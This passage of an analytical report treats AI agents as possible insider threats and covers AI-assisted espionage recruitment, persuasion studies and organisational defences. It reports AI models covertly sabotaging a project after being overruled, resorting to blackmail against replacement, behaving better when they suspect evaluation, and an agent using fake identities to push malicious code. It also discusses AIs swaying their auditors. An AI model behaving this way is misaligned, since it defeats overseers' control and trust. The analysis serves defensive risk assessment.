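Copies of one model share the same training, so they may all respond alike to an outsider who asks for help, whereas people differ in how willing they are. This weakens any defence that relies on copies checking one another. But copies don't always act identically. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the research project in some runs and not in others, so one copy's refusal is little assurance that the next will refuse.

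An organisation can record everything an AI agent reads and writes, which it can rarely do with an employee's private conversations. It may therefore discover a recruitment attempt even if the agent doesn't report it. But the record helps only if someone reviews it, and if the reviewer is another copy of the same model, it may repeat the agent's bad judgement.

### Inducements without pay or family

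An outsider can't usefully offer an agent a salary or threaten its relatives. An agent also has no wages or shares to lose, so the smallest bribe in the earlier formula, *pL* + *m*, depends almost entirely on *m*, the agent's unwillingness to do the thing at all. That unwillingness comes from its training and instructions.

Training can strengthen this resistance. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training agents to protect a client's information when dealing with a party whose interests differ from the client's. The trained agents disclosed less and achieved better results for the client, so they were not simply refusing to talk.

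Some inducements used to recruit people may have rough counterparts for AI agents. The espionage experiment resembles an appeal to ideology, and the blackmail experiment suggests that a threat of replacement can influence a model's behaviour. Martin and Mercer report that flattery and polite wording can affect language models' performance, that nearly all mainstream models tend to be sycophantic, and that training models to follow instructions tends to make them easier to manipulate. A model trained on human writing may reproduce how people respond to praise or pressure without feeling vanity or fear.

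For the same reason, Nozick's test for a threat, which is whether refusing would leave the recipient worse off, is hard to apply to a model. A person who refuses a blackmailer clearly would be worse off, but nobody has established whether replacement leaves a model worse off in any sense that matters to it. A security team can observe that a threat changed the model's behaviour without settling that question.

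### Grievance without resentment

Martin and Mercer write that AI systems do not act on grievances against their managers. But the simulation in which Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged a research project looks like the familiar case of an overruled employee. The model objected twice to a decision, the project leader restricted its permission to post comments, and it then secretly worked against the decision.

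Unlike a human insider, the agent learned of these events only from a record of earlier messages that it read when the simulation began. An organisation can therefore change an agent's apparent history by controlling which records the agent reads, which it can't do with a person who remembers a humiliation.

The findings of Kutasov and colleagues also suggest that resentment may be the wrong explanation. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude. Resentment should not depend on the AI's name, so the result fits better with the model playing a character, and with its safety training having mostly shaped the character called Claude. The sabotage could still do harm, but the remedy would be different. A sympathetic manager might calm an angry researcher, whereas a developer would need to find out what in the model's training or instructions produced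 the behaviour.

### Verification and repeated tests

Toebbe could ask his buyer for a signal from a government building, but an agent often has only text to judge who is speaking. *Loyal Agents* points out that an agent must work out whose interests it represents and who has the authority to see particular information. An organisation can make this easier by giving the agent a way to authenticate instructions outside the text. This would help against impostors, but not against an outsider whose argument the agent accepts.

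An organisation can test an agent far more thoroughly than it could test an employee. It can present the same approach hundreds of times without the expense, resentment or legal difficulties of sting operations on employees. If a model would cooperate in 1% of cases, 300 independent tests have about a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. With only 20 tests, a model that would misbehave 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not tamper in any of 20 runs of the fraud simulation, which is encouraging but does not rule out a fairly high rate of tampering.

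Repeated tests can also miss a secret loyalty that is rarely active. If the loyalty becomes active in only one situation in a million, ten thousand randomly chosen tests would have about a 1% chance of including that situation. More random testing would be an inefficient way to find it.

The agent may also recognise the test. In the 2025 experiments, Claude resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it concluded that it was being evaluated. A company whose tests all looked artificial could badly underestimate the danger. The same finding offers some hope for deterrence, because an agent that can't tell tests from real work might behave well in both, even though it wouldn't face prison or dismissal like a person caught in a sting.

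Investigators face a similar problem after an incident. According to Mother Jones, those who examined the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, although it was one of the models that took part in the attack. They found no specific case of it lying but were not confident they would have noticed one.

### Should organisations treat AI as an insider?

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from the research organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that organisations should treat AI models as potential insider threats where the stakes are high. The memo focuses on the US government and argues that AI models meet its definition of an insider threat because they have authorised access and can do harm with it. Models already work on classified American military networks, and more than 1.3 million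 people have used the military's GenAI.mil service.

Existing programmes to manage insider risk may miss AI agents because most of their rules refer to a person. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and limiting the harm it can do if testing and monitoring fail. RUSI's commentary similarly suggests adapting the checks that employers make before and after trusting someone. It also warns that hostile states and criminals could subvert AI systems, perhaps using AI systems of their own.

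The main objection is that the word "insider" encourages people to assume human motives. Martin and Mercer's *I'm Sorry Dave* warns about this even while defending the comparison. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) is less cautious. It uses the term "agentic insider threat" for a model that pursues the wrong goals because of its training, with no outside adversary, and describes the human analogy as precise. It claims that the most dangerous human insiders are those who have absorbed a subtly wrong version of their organisation's goals, whereas Martin and Mercer hold that recruited insiders can do the most harm.

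The survey also claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat. The claim is true only because the survey defines the threat as a model that behaves correctly in every such evaluation and differently afterwards. Real models may not pass every evaluation, and Lynch and colleagues found many failures by testing.

The case for treating agents as insiders survives this objection because it depends on access rather than motive. An organisation should limit and monitor an agent's access whether a harmful action comes from persuasion, a training error or a planted instruction. But Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. They acknowledge that misbehaviour in a laboratory may not carry over to deployment. Correcting an agent also differs from correcting a person, because a developer can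 retrain a model in a way no employer can retrain an employee. Legal penalties may deter an employee, but Martin and Mercer think it unclear whether an AI system could be accountable at all.

An employer that catches one recruited human reviewer can remove that person and investigate the rest of the team. But if it finds that an outsider persuaded one AI agent to hide an alert, it has reason to suspect every copy of that model in a similar job, and may have to suspend them all until it knows why the agent agreed.

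## AI systems as recruiters

When an intelligence officer uses an AI model to choose targets and write to them, the officer is the recruiter and the model is a tool. An AI system is a recruiter only if it seeks a person's secret cooperation for its own ends. AI companies have published several accounts of people using their models as recruiting tools. There appears to be no public case of an AI system recruiting someone for itself, although at least one has tried to deceive a stranger into helping it.

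### A recruitment attempt in Syria

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, contains the fullest account of AI-assisted recruitment. It describes someone working in Chinese who used Claude to track Uyghurs in Syria, particularly fighters who had recently joined the new Syrian army. The Chinese government classes their units as terrorist groups.

The operator had used other software to copy messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude organised this material into records in Chinese and helped pick out people who might have access to the units. Over several days, the operator contacted some of them and offered to pay for reports on the units. Claude drafted the messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they arrived and, in the role of an expert, checked whether the messages were convincing. It therefore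 helped with most of the recruitment cycle, from spotting people to making the proposal.

The operator also looked for people with family still in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Anthropic points out that only someone working with security services inside China could use those relatives as leverage. The offers of money may therefore have carried a threat, although Anthropic does not report that anyone was threatened.

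Anthropic says the operator tried to recruit people, but it does not report that anyone agreed. Some targets must have answered, because Claude translated their replies. But Anthropic could see only what passed through its own service, which may not have included any later meeting, payment or delivery. It is also unclear how many targets were insiders, such as soldiers in the units, rather than outsiders, such as neighbours who had noticed where the soldiers lived.

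Anthropic found that the operation's priorities matched those of Chinese state security, but judged, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor rather than a state agency. The operator also used Claude to draft bids for government surveillance contracts, which fits that judgement. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the report and that the government opposes smears against the country, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*.

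Claude refused several requests, including some for help with covert interrogation and with creating fake personas on a large scale, but the operator still used it to approach people.

### Other cases, and who gets caught

In June 2025 OpenAI described users who regularly asked its models to translate messages from Chinese into English. The messages seemed designed to draw information out of their recipients. Some appeared on social media as replies to journalists and researchers, but OpenAI could not confirm that the users had sent them all. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), an American think tank, concluded from the requests that the users were probably proxies or contractors rather than members of China's Ministry of State Security.

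Another group used ChatGPT to write emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy, according to CyberScoop. The emails invited American state officials and policy analysts to give paid advice to the consultancy's clients. This closely resembles the method the Five Eyes agencies warned about in June 2026, except that the group wrote to people directly instead of waiting for them to answer an advertisement.

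These cases are weak evidence that contractors use AI for recruitment more than intelligence services do, because AI companies can only report the users they catch. An intelligence service that ran a freely available model on its own computers would leave no record with any AI company, so the known cases probably over-represent careless users. Anthropic also says that it chose its cases because they were notable and new, rather than typical.

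### Which costs AI lowers

The Syrian case suggests that AI makes it much easier to find people and write to them in their own language. The operator spoke no Arabic and, without Claude, would have needed analysts to read the group chats and a translator who knew the dialect.

AI can also keep up many conversations. The best evidence comes from fraud. In the same report, Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas on these apps talked with at least 25,000 people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a smaller romance scam aimed at young men in Indonesia. The scammers used an automated chatbot and also prompted ChatGPT themselves to write messages. Like these scammers, a recruiter who spends months getting to know a target has to put time into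 friendly conversation.

However, the dating studio also had to hire real people to appear on live video calls and follow users on social media, mainly to make users less suspicious. AI-generated video may eventually replace some of them. But the easier it becomes to fake a person, the less a video call proves, and a potential recruit has more to lose than someone on a dating app. Toebbe, the American engineer, asked his supposed buyer for a signal from a government building. A language model could have written the buyer's emails but could not have placed that signal.

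AI also does little to make paying a recruit easier. Somebody still has to provide the money and get it to the recruit without leaving an obvious trail. A chatbot also can't meet a recruit in person. Binasaker, the Saudi aide, gave Abouammo a watch in person, and their relationship had begun with an office tour. AI could help a human recruiter prepare for such a meeting, but the recruiter would still have to take the risk of going.

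AI therefore mainly lowers *c*, the cost of making the approach, in the earlier rule for when an approach is worthwhile. In the earlier mass-messaging example, a recruit is worth 10 and one target in ten reports the approach, at an average loss of 0.005 per target. If one target in a hundred would accept, the expected gain is 0.1 per target. The approach is not worth making if an officer's time puts *c* at 0.5 per target, but it becomes worthwhile if AI reduces *c* to 0.02.

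At those rates, a recruiter who approached 1,000 people would get ten acceptances and 100 reports. The employers would learn that someone was approaching their staff, but not which ten had agreed. Those ten would then want proof, payment and instructions, and this is the part of the recruiter's work that AI does least to reduce. So AI may at first greatly increase the number of approaches, including to people such as data labellers who were not previously worth an officer's time, while increasing the number of working recruits by less.

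### The persuasion experiments

That reasoning assumes that AI does not change *a*, the chance that a target accepts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether it might. In its four experiments, 6,923 online participants had 18,978 conversations with human or AI persuaders.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

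The researchers gave the human persuaders a good chance of winning. They chose the strongest members of the public through a four-round tournament. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who picked the topics and did about eight hours of paid research each. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had each typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers in all three groups could win up to £1,000.

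| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

AI therefore shifted opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and no individual human persuader reliably did better. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1 (calculated slightly differently from the table), but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

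The remaining experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from the same firm. The firm had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

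### From winning an argument to recruiting an insider

If AI were about three times as good as a skilled officer at recruiting insiders, a workforce that had been a poor target would become a good one. In the earlier example, an engineer had a one-in-ten chance of accepting, and an approach was worthwhile only if the chance of a report was below 20%. Tripling the chance of acceptance would raise that limit to 60%.

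But the threefold figure compares the average number of pennies given. A recruiter needs agreement from someone who would otherwise have refused, and the nearest equivalent in the experiment is the share of participants who gave anything. That share was 6 percentage points higher for AI than for the canvassers. Participants also had little to lose by agreeing, as with the small requests in the research behind RASCLS, because giving is legal and could cost them at most £1. Hackenburg and colleagues describe their experiment as low-stakes and cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were unrelated.

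An AI recruiter would also have trouble using AI's main advantage, because a supposed human consultant who answered every message within a second with 300 words of fact-filled argument would look suspicious. An AI posing as a person must write at something like human speed, and at that speed it only matched the coached debaters. This suggests that a disguised AI would have little or no advantage over the best human persuaders, although a cheap program that argues as well as an elite debater would still be more persuasive than most people.

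Overseers may be harder to persuade than the participants were. AI's lead was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the topic and 5.4 among those who knew more, and an overseer knows far more about AI models than most people know about British policy. The participants had also chosen to take part and were paid to talk, whereas an employee can ignore a stranger's message. But participants were very poor at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones, and an expert in AI safety might be no better than they were at judging whether a stranger is who they claim to be.

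Recruitment can also take months, and the effects may not last that long. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation after four and a half months. A recruiter would talk to the target more than once, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations with AI would maintain or increase the effect.

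Participants in the experiments were also not asked to keep a secret. Someone might come to agree with a stranger about AI policy and still tell the security office that the stranger had asked for test results. An AI recruiter would also have to keep the person from reporting the request, and there is no evidence on whether AI can do this.

The results apply best to recruitment by ideology. An overseer who is unsure whether a model's weights should be public is like a participant who is unsure about a policy, and arguments might change the overseer's mind. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people. But believing that a company should publish its model is very different from secretly copying it. Most employees who disagree with their company either say so openly or keep quiet.

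### An AI system that seeks help for itself

According to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent in an AISI test in July 2026 used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

The agent was attempting deception rather than recruitment, since it tried to make the code look legitimate. There is also no good reason to think it had goals of its own. AISI concluded that it was trying to finish the cybersecurity task it had been given, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The institute had deliberately switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, and it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. The incident is evidence that an agent can decide to seek a person's help and invent identities to get it, but not that an agent could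 persuade someone to cooperate knowingly.

The models in the blackmail experiments tried to influence someone with a threat, but they acted as insiders at the simulated company rather than as an outside party.

An AI system seeking an overseer's secret help would have some advantages over a human recruiter. If the overseer's job was to test the system, they would already be in contact, and nobody would find their conversations strange. The system could also write long replies quickly, because it would not have to pretend to be human. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that AI systems with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit them. The main obstacle is that the system would have to make its request in conversations that the developer can record. It would also have little to offer, because it could not easily pay anyone and an overseer would have no way to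 enforce its promises.

### Attachment to AI models

An AI system trying to recruit insiders might be able to rely on their affection for it. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. Users protested again when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Some people therefore care enough about a particular model to campaign for it. But they were customers openly and legally asking a company to keep a product, and their protests are not evidence that any of them would have betrayed an employer.

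Research on attachment has similar limits. In 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers did not control how much each person used it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. They also did not measure what people would do for the chatbot if it asked.

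The dating apps are even weaker evidence of loyalty to AI, because the studio had told users they were talking to people. Some users may have become attached to the personas, and a recruiter could exploit that kind of attachment, as romance scammers do, but the victim would be loyal to an imaginary person.

The closest known case of an overseer taking a model's side dates from 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing the company's LaMDA chatbot, became convinced that it was sentient. He said that it had asked for a lawyer and that he had invited one to talk to it. He published some of his conversations with it, and Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. Lemoine made his case in public, so he was not a recruit. An overseer who felt the same way but kept quiet could leave a model's worst answers out of a test report. This would be recruitment only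 if the model had prompted the overseer to do it.

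## What lowers the risk

Employers have more control over how much a single recruit could do than over recruitment itself. They can't stop outsiders from looking for recruits or know in advance who would agree.

### Shared authority

Suppose that any of *n* people at an AI company can approve a release alone, and that each has a probability *p* of being a recruit. If each case is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of them is a recruit is

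1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

For 50 people and *p* = 0.2%, this is 9.5%. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, so this figure and any variation on it are only illustrative.

If the company requires two approvals, an outsider needs two recruits. The chance of at least two is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> − *np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>,

where the last term is the chance of exactly one. With the same inputs, the result is about 0.46%. A second approval therefore cuts the risk by a factor of about 20, even though the staff are no more honest than before.

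That gain shrinks quickly if the approvers influence each other. Abouammo introduced a colleague at Twitter to his Saudi contact, and a recruit at an AI company might do the same. If a lone recruit could bring in a second approver one time in five, the risk would rise from 0.46% to 2.3%. It would rise by the same amount if honest approvers signed one request in five without reading it.

The company can make a partner less useful by having software choose the second approver at random. A recruit with one partner among 49 colleagues would have about a 2% chance of getting that partner on any one request. But a recruit who could withdraw and resubmit a request would have a better-than-even chance of getting the partner within 34 attempts, so someone should also review withdrawn requests.

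Outsiders who know about a two-person rule can also target both people. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects security failures from banks, armies and other organisations as lessons for nuclear sites. One was the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where it took two managers to open the vault. Thieves dressed as policemen came to the managers' homes, seized both families and stole £26 million from the bank. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part, but a court acquitted him.

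A delay might have helped, because holding two families for a week is much harder than holding them overnight, but it would do little against a government that can threaten an employee's parents for years.

The calculation changes again if the approvers are 50 copies of one AI model that always respond alike. An argument that persuades one copy then persuades them all, so the chance of at least two compromised approvers equals the chance of at least one, and the second approval adds nothing. If the chance of persuading the model were 0.2%, the risk would be lower than it is for 50 independent people. But 0.2% is probably too low for a model, because an outsider with access to the same model elsewhere could try many arguments on it without the company finding out. If that raised the chance to 5%, the risk would be about 11 times the figure for independent people.

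Pairing a model with a person would work better. If the model has a 5% chance of failing and the person a 0.2% chance, both fail only 0.01% of the time, provided the person doesn't simply follow the model's recommendation.

Two people should have to approve a release, but when two people read an alert, either should be able to escalate it alone. In both cases, one honest person can prevent the harm. For the same reason, one person should be able to halt a release. A recruit from a movement that opposes AI could abuse this power, but everyone would notice the halt and managers could reverse it.

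The rule adds work and slows decisions, so a company would probably limit it to the few decisions that could do serious damage.

### What the other measures change

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | The number of people worth recruiting | Slower work, and fewer honest people who might notice a problem |
| Vetting | The chance that a planted or already compromised person gets the job | Misses people whose circumstances change later |
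| Contact reporting without punishment | The chance that the employer hears about an approach | Staff have to believe the promise |
| Help with debts and threats | The pressure to agree | An employer may be unable to protect relatives abroad |
| Fair handling of complaints | The resentment that a recruiter can use | Does nothing about recruits who have no complaint |
| Monitoring | The chance of discovery after someone agrees | False alarms, and the people who monitor may be recruits |

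The evidence for all of these measures is mostly case studies and reasoning about incentives. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* draws on 35 years of research and still reports significant gaps.

### Narrow access

If the company in the example cut its approvers from 50 to 10, the chance of at least one recruit would fall from 9.5% to 2.0%. The chance of at least two would fall by a much larger factor, from 0.46% to 0.018%, because 50 people form 1,225 possible pairs and 10 people form only 45.

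But this assumes *p* stays the same. A recruiter with fewer useful targets can spend more effort on each. If *p* rose to 1%, the two figures would be 9.6% and 0.43%, close to their original values. The true effect is probably between these two cases, since someone is likely to report repeated approaches within a small team.

The experts whom RAND interviewed for its 2024 study of model weights disagreed about how many people should have access to them. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested a compromise in which people use the weights through software that makes copying difficult. An employer could apply the same idea to overseers by showing people who review alerts only the cases assigned to them, and by hiding each evaluator's results from the others until all have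 finished.

OpenAI limited how many employees could see sensitive work, such as new algorithms, and where they could discuss it, according to a 2025 Financial Times report relayed by Wilkins in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. This may well make spying harder, but it can also weaken oversight, because a safety researcher who doesn't know that a project exists can't object to it.

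### Vetting and reliability programmes

Bunn and Sagan warn managers not to assume that background checks will solve the problem. Aldrich Ames passed lie-detector tests. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian facility in 1992, had been a trusted employee there for many years. In many of the cases from outside the nuclear industry, no sign of trouble appeared until long after the person was hired. This fits CPNI's finding that most known British insiders decided to misuse their access after they joined.

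Vetting is most useful against infiltration. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get American technology jobs. A careful identity check could catch such a candidate. The paper recommends repeating the vetting periodically, and whenever someone's access changes significantly, to notice later changes in an employee's finances, travel or behaviour.

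The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program goes further. People in the most sensitive nuclear jobs go through a supervisor's review, a medical and psychological assessment and a security review every year, along with random drug and alcohol tests. A supervisor can take someone off sensitive work while officials look into a concern.

Such programmes depend on people acting on what they see. Bunn and Sagan illustrate this with Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. He had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years, and an FBI-led task force had some of his emails to a foreign terrorist. But removing an officer was slow and difficult, and the Army was short of people with his skills. Staff at each post destroyed their detailed notes on him when he moved on, and the formal evaluations that went with him were all positive.

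An AI company could easily make the same mistakes with a specialist it can't replace, or a contractor who moves between developers. Reliability programmes also screen mainly for distress, drug use and erratic behaviour, and a disciplined recruit may show none of these. We can't judge from Hasan's case how often such programmes succeed, because Bunn and Sagan deliberately collected failures.

Annual medical and psychological reviews are intrusive. Employees who think treatment for depression could end their career may avoid it. Such reviews would be hard to justify for thousands of staff, but easier to justify for the few who could move a model's weights or switch off its safeguards.

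### Reporting and support

An employee's report can expose a recruiter before anyone has agreed to help, as happened at Tesla. Investigating a report takes little effort, and a mistaken one usually does little harm because the person accused is an outsider rather than a colleague.

Protection from punishment matters most to people who have already done a small favour for a recruiter. In the earlier example of gradual commitment, a promise that nobody would lose their job for admitting early favours might reduce the loss from 70 to 40 for someone who stops and reports. Carrying on would still mean a loss of 60, so reporting would become the better choice. The promise should have limits. For example, it could cover people who come forward before investigators contact them, but not someone who has already handed over a model's weights.

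A report is more useful if other companies also hear about it. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing information about threats and incidents as the second most important of the measures they considered. Bunn and Sagan found that nuclear organisations routinely shared lessons about accidents but had nothing comparable for security. AI companies have similar reasons to keep quiet, because they compete with each other and worry about their reputations and antitrust law.

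Support from an employer reduces the pressures that a recruiter might exploit. The employer could lend the indebted evaluator from the earlier example $60,000, which is small compared with the value of an unpublished model. But the evaluator may not ask for the loan if the person who approves it also decides who keeps their access. The employer could assign these decisions to different people and involve the security team only if an outsider has contacted the evaluator.

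Threats to family are harder to guard against. Bunn and Sagan cite a review of major crimes that found such coercion often works, and they argue that no background check can stop people from acting to protect their families. An employer can at least let a threatened employee move to other work immediately, on full pay and with nothing negative added to their record. The employee could then truthfully tell the recruiter that they no longer have access. This might not satisfy the recruiter, so the employer should also involve the authorities and, where possible, help the relatives leave.

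### Complaints and monitoring

Fair handling of complaints can remove a grievance before a recruiter finds it, and protected whistleblower channels give employees another place to take one. Bunn and Sagan report that disgruntled workers carried out many of the known acts of nuclear sabotage. They give two examples, which they think were mainly meant as messages to management. In 2012, someone apparently put coolant into the oil system of a backup generator at the San Onofre plant in California. In 1982, an insider named Rodney Wilkinson set off explosives on a reactor at South Africa's Koeberg plant before it began operating.

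Better management might have prevented the San Onofre incident. It seems much less likely to have prevented the Koeberg bombing, because Wilkinson was working with the African National Congress, which was fighting apartheid. Employers should handle complaints fairly anyway, but doing so will not deter a recruit who acts from political conviction.

Monitoring raises the chance of discovering an insider who has already been recruited. It works best on actions that leave records, such as copying files. Ordinary access logs may miss secrets that an employee gets by questioning an unreleased model. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the American online national security law journal *Just Security*, therefore recommends logging staff's questions to such models and the answers.

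A suppressed alert leaves less evidence, but a second team can reread a random sample of closed cases. If it rereads 5%, it has a 5% chance of finding a single suppressed alert, but a 40% chance of finding at least one of ten. It can do better by concentrating on serious cases. Suppose reviewers close 10,000 alerts a year, of which 200 are serious. Rereading all 200 and 5% of the rest would take 690 reviews and cover the alerts a recruiter is most likely to care about. An automated monitor should decide which alerts are serious, since a recruited reviewer would have a reason to mark an important one as trivial.

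The people who monitor staff are insiders too. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded facilities outside the nuclear industry. Adding guards therefore doesn't automatically make a site safer. An AI company should limit what its investigators can see and have someone else check their decisions.

Close monitoring of employees produces false alarms and can make them resentful. Monitoring their decisions and access to models is easier to defend than monitoring their friendships.

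### The dispute over foreign staff

Some people want AI companies to restrict the hiring of foreigners. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic who resigned in September 2026, says he is "90% sure" that Chinese spies are already inside both companies. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, he supports mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring rules like those for aerospace companies. The 90% figure is best treated as one former employee's opinion, because the article gives no evidence for it.

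The US government has considered something similar. Just Security cites a report that administration officials suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from a June 2026 executive order after companies objected. That month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

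One of Bunn and Sagan's cases seems to support exclusion. In 1984, after the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer edge of her compound. She refused because she thought it would damage her reputation as a secular leader. Two Sikh guards killed her that October. But Bunn and Sagan collected failures, so their cases leave out the many guards who stayed loyal to leaders at odds with their community. The officials' suggestion was also a response to a specific, recent conflict rather than a permanent rule about nationality.

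Just Security's July 2026 article argues for vetting based on risk instead. It starts from the size of the foreign workforce. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. By another estimate, 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China.

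American defence and semiconductor companies already use "technology control plans", which set out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. Just Security proposes a version for AI companies with three levels of scrutiny. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous capabilities would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face continuing review and checks similar to those for a security clearance, including checks of their finances.

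The review of contacts would look for things such as regular travel to certain countries, business ties there, or continuing contact with those countries' nationals or agents. Many Chinese researchers would still get more scrutiny than their colleagues, simply because they phone their parents. But unlike an exclusion rule, the review could distinguish someone who left China as a child from someone with a business partner in a Chinese state company, and it would also cover an American with such a partner. American export rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so a ban based on those rules would not have applied to Alfozan, whether or not the charge against him is true.

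Exclusion could also help the countries it is meant to guard against. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, calls exclusion "strategic self-harm" that would drive away talent and speed up China's efforts to become self-sufficient. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that a researcher denied a government grant on security grounds still has the idea and now has a reason to seek money elsewhere, perhaps from a hostile government. Both arguments are plausible, but neither includes an estimate of how many people would leave or what they would take with them.

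Restrictions can backfire. China, for example, requires the spouses and children of some leading AI executives to get official approval before travelling abroad, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The article suggests that such rules may lead ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers.

#### What a company can find out

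Risk-based vetting works only if someone can do the checks properly. Gekker and colleagues say that commercial background checks typically cover criminal records and past employment. These checks can't reveal contact with a foreign intelligence service or vulnerability to blackmail. A government clearance covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, among other things, and lying during the process can be a crime.

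State law can make it harder to vet candidates. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. In Senate testimony quoted by Just Security, Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, said companies can't share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. But the California rules also let an innocent candidate correct a mistake.

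Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give companies only a recommendation about access. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 listed vetting among the kinds of help that agencies may offer AI companies. A government recommendation would solve the companies' problem, but the candidate might never learn why they lost the job. It would also give officials influence over who oversees AI models, including models that the government wants to use. An independent appeal would reduce both risks.

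Government vetting can also be careless. Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had two people to check more than 27,000 research awards and now plans to use automated tools. University representatives said that such tools had already produced false conclusions about research with Chinese partners. The article also describes the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges. If AI companies adopted similar software, a person would still have to judge what each contact meant.

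The case for risk-based vetting is stronger than the case for exclusion, mainly because vetting considers what a person could do. However, no one has shown that reviewing foreign contacts identifies recruits. When a review finds that an employee's parents live within a hostile government's reach, the employer should respond with support as well as scrutiny, because the employee may be a victim of coercion.

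### Where AI companies stand

AI companies are hiring people who know how spies work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a November 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. An FBI veteran of nearly 24 years has run OpenAI's corporate security since August 2025. Meta's most advanced AI team works in a building that other employees can't enter.

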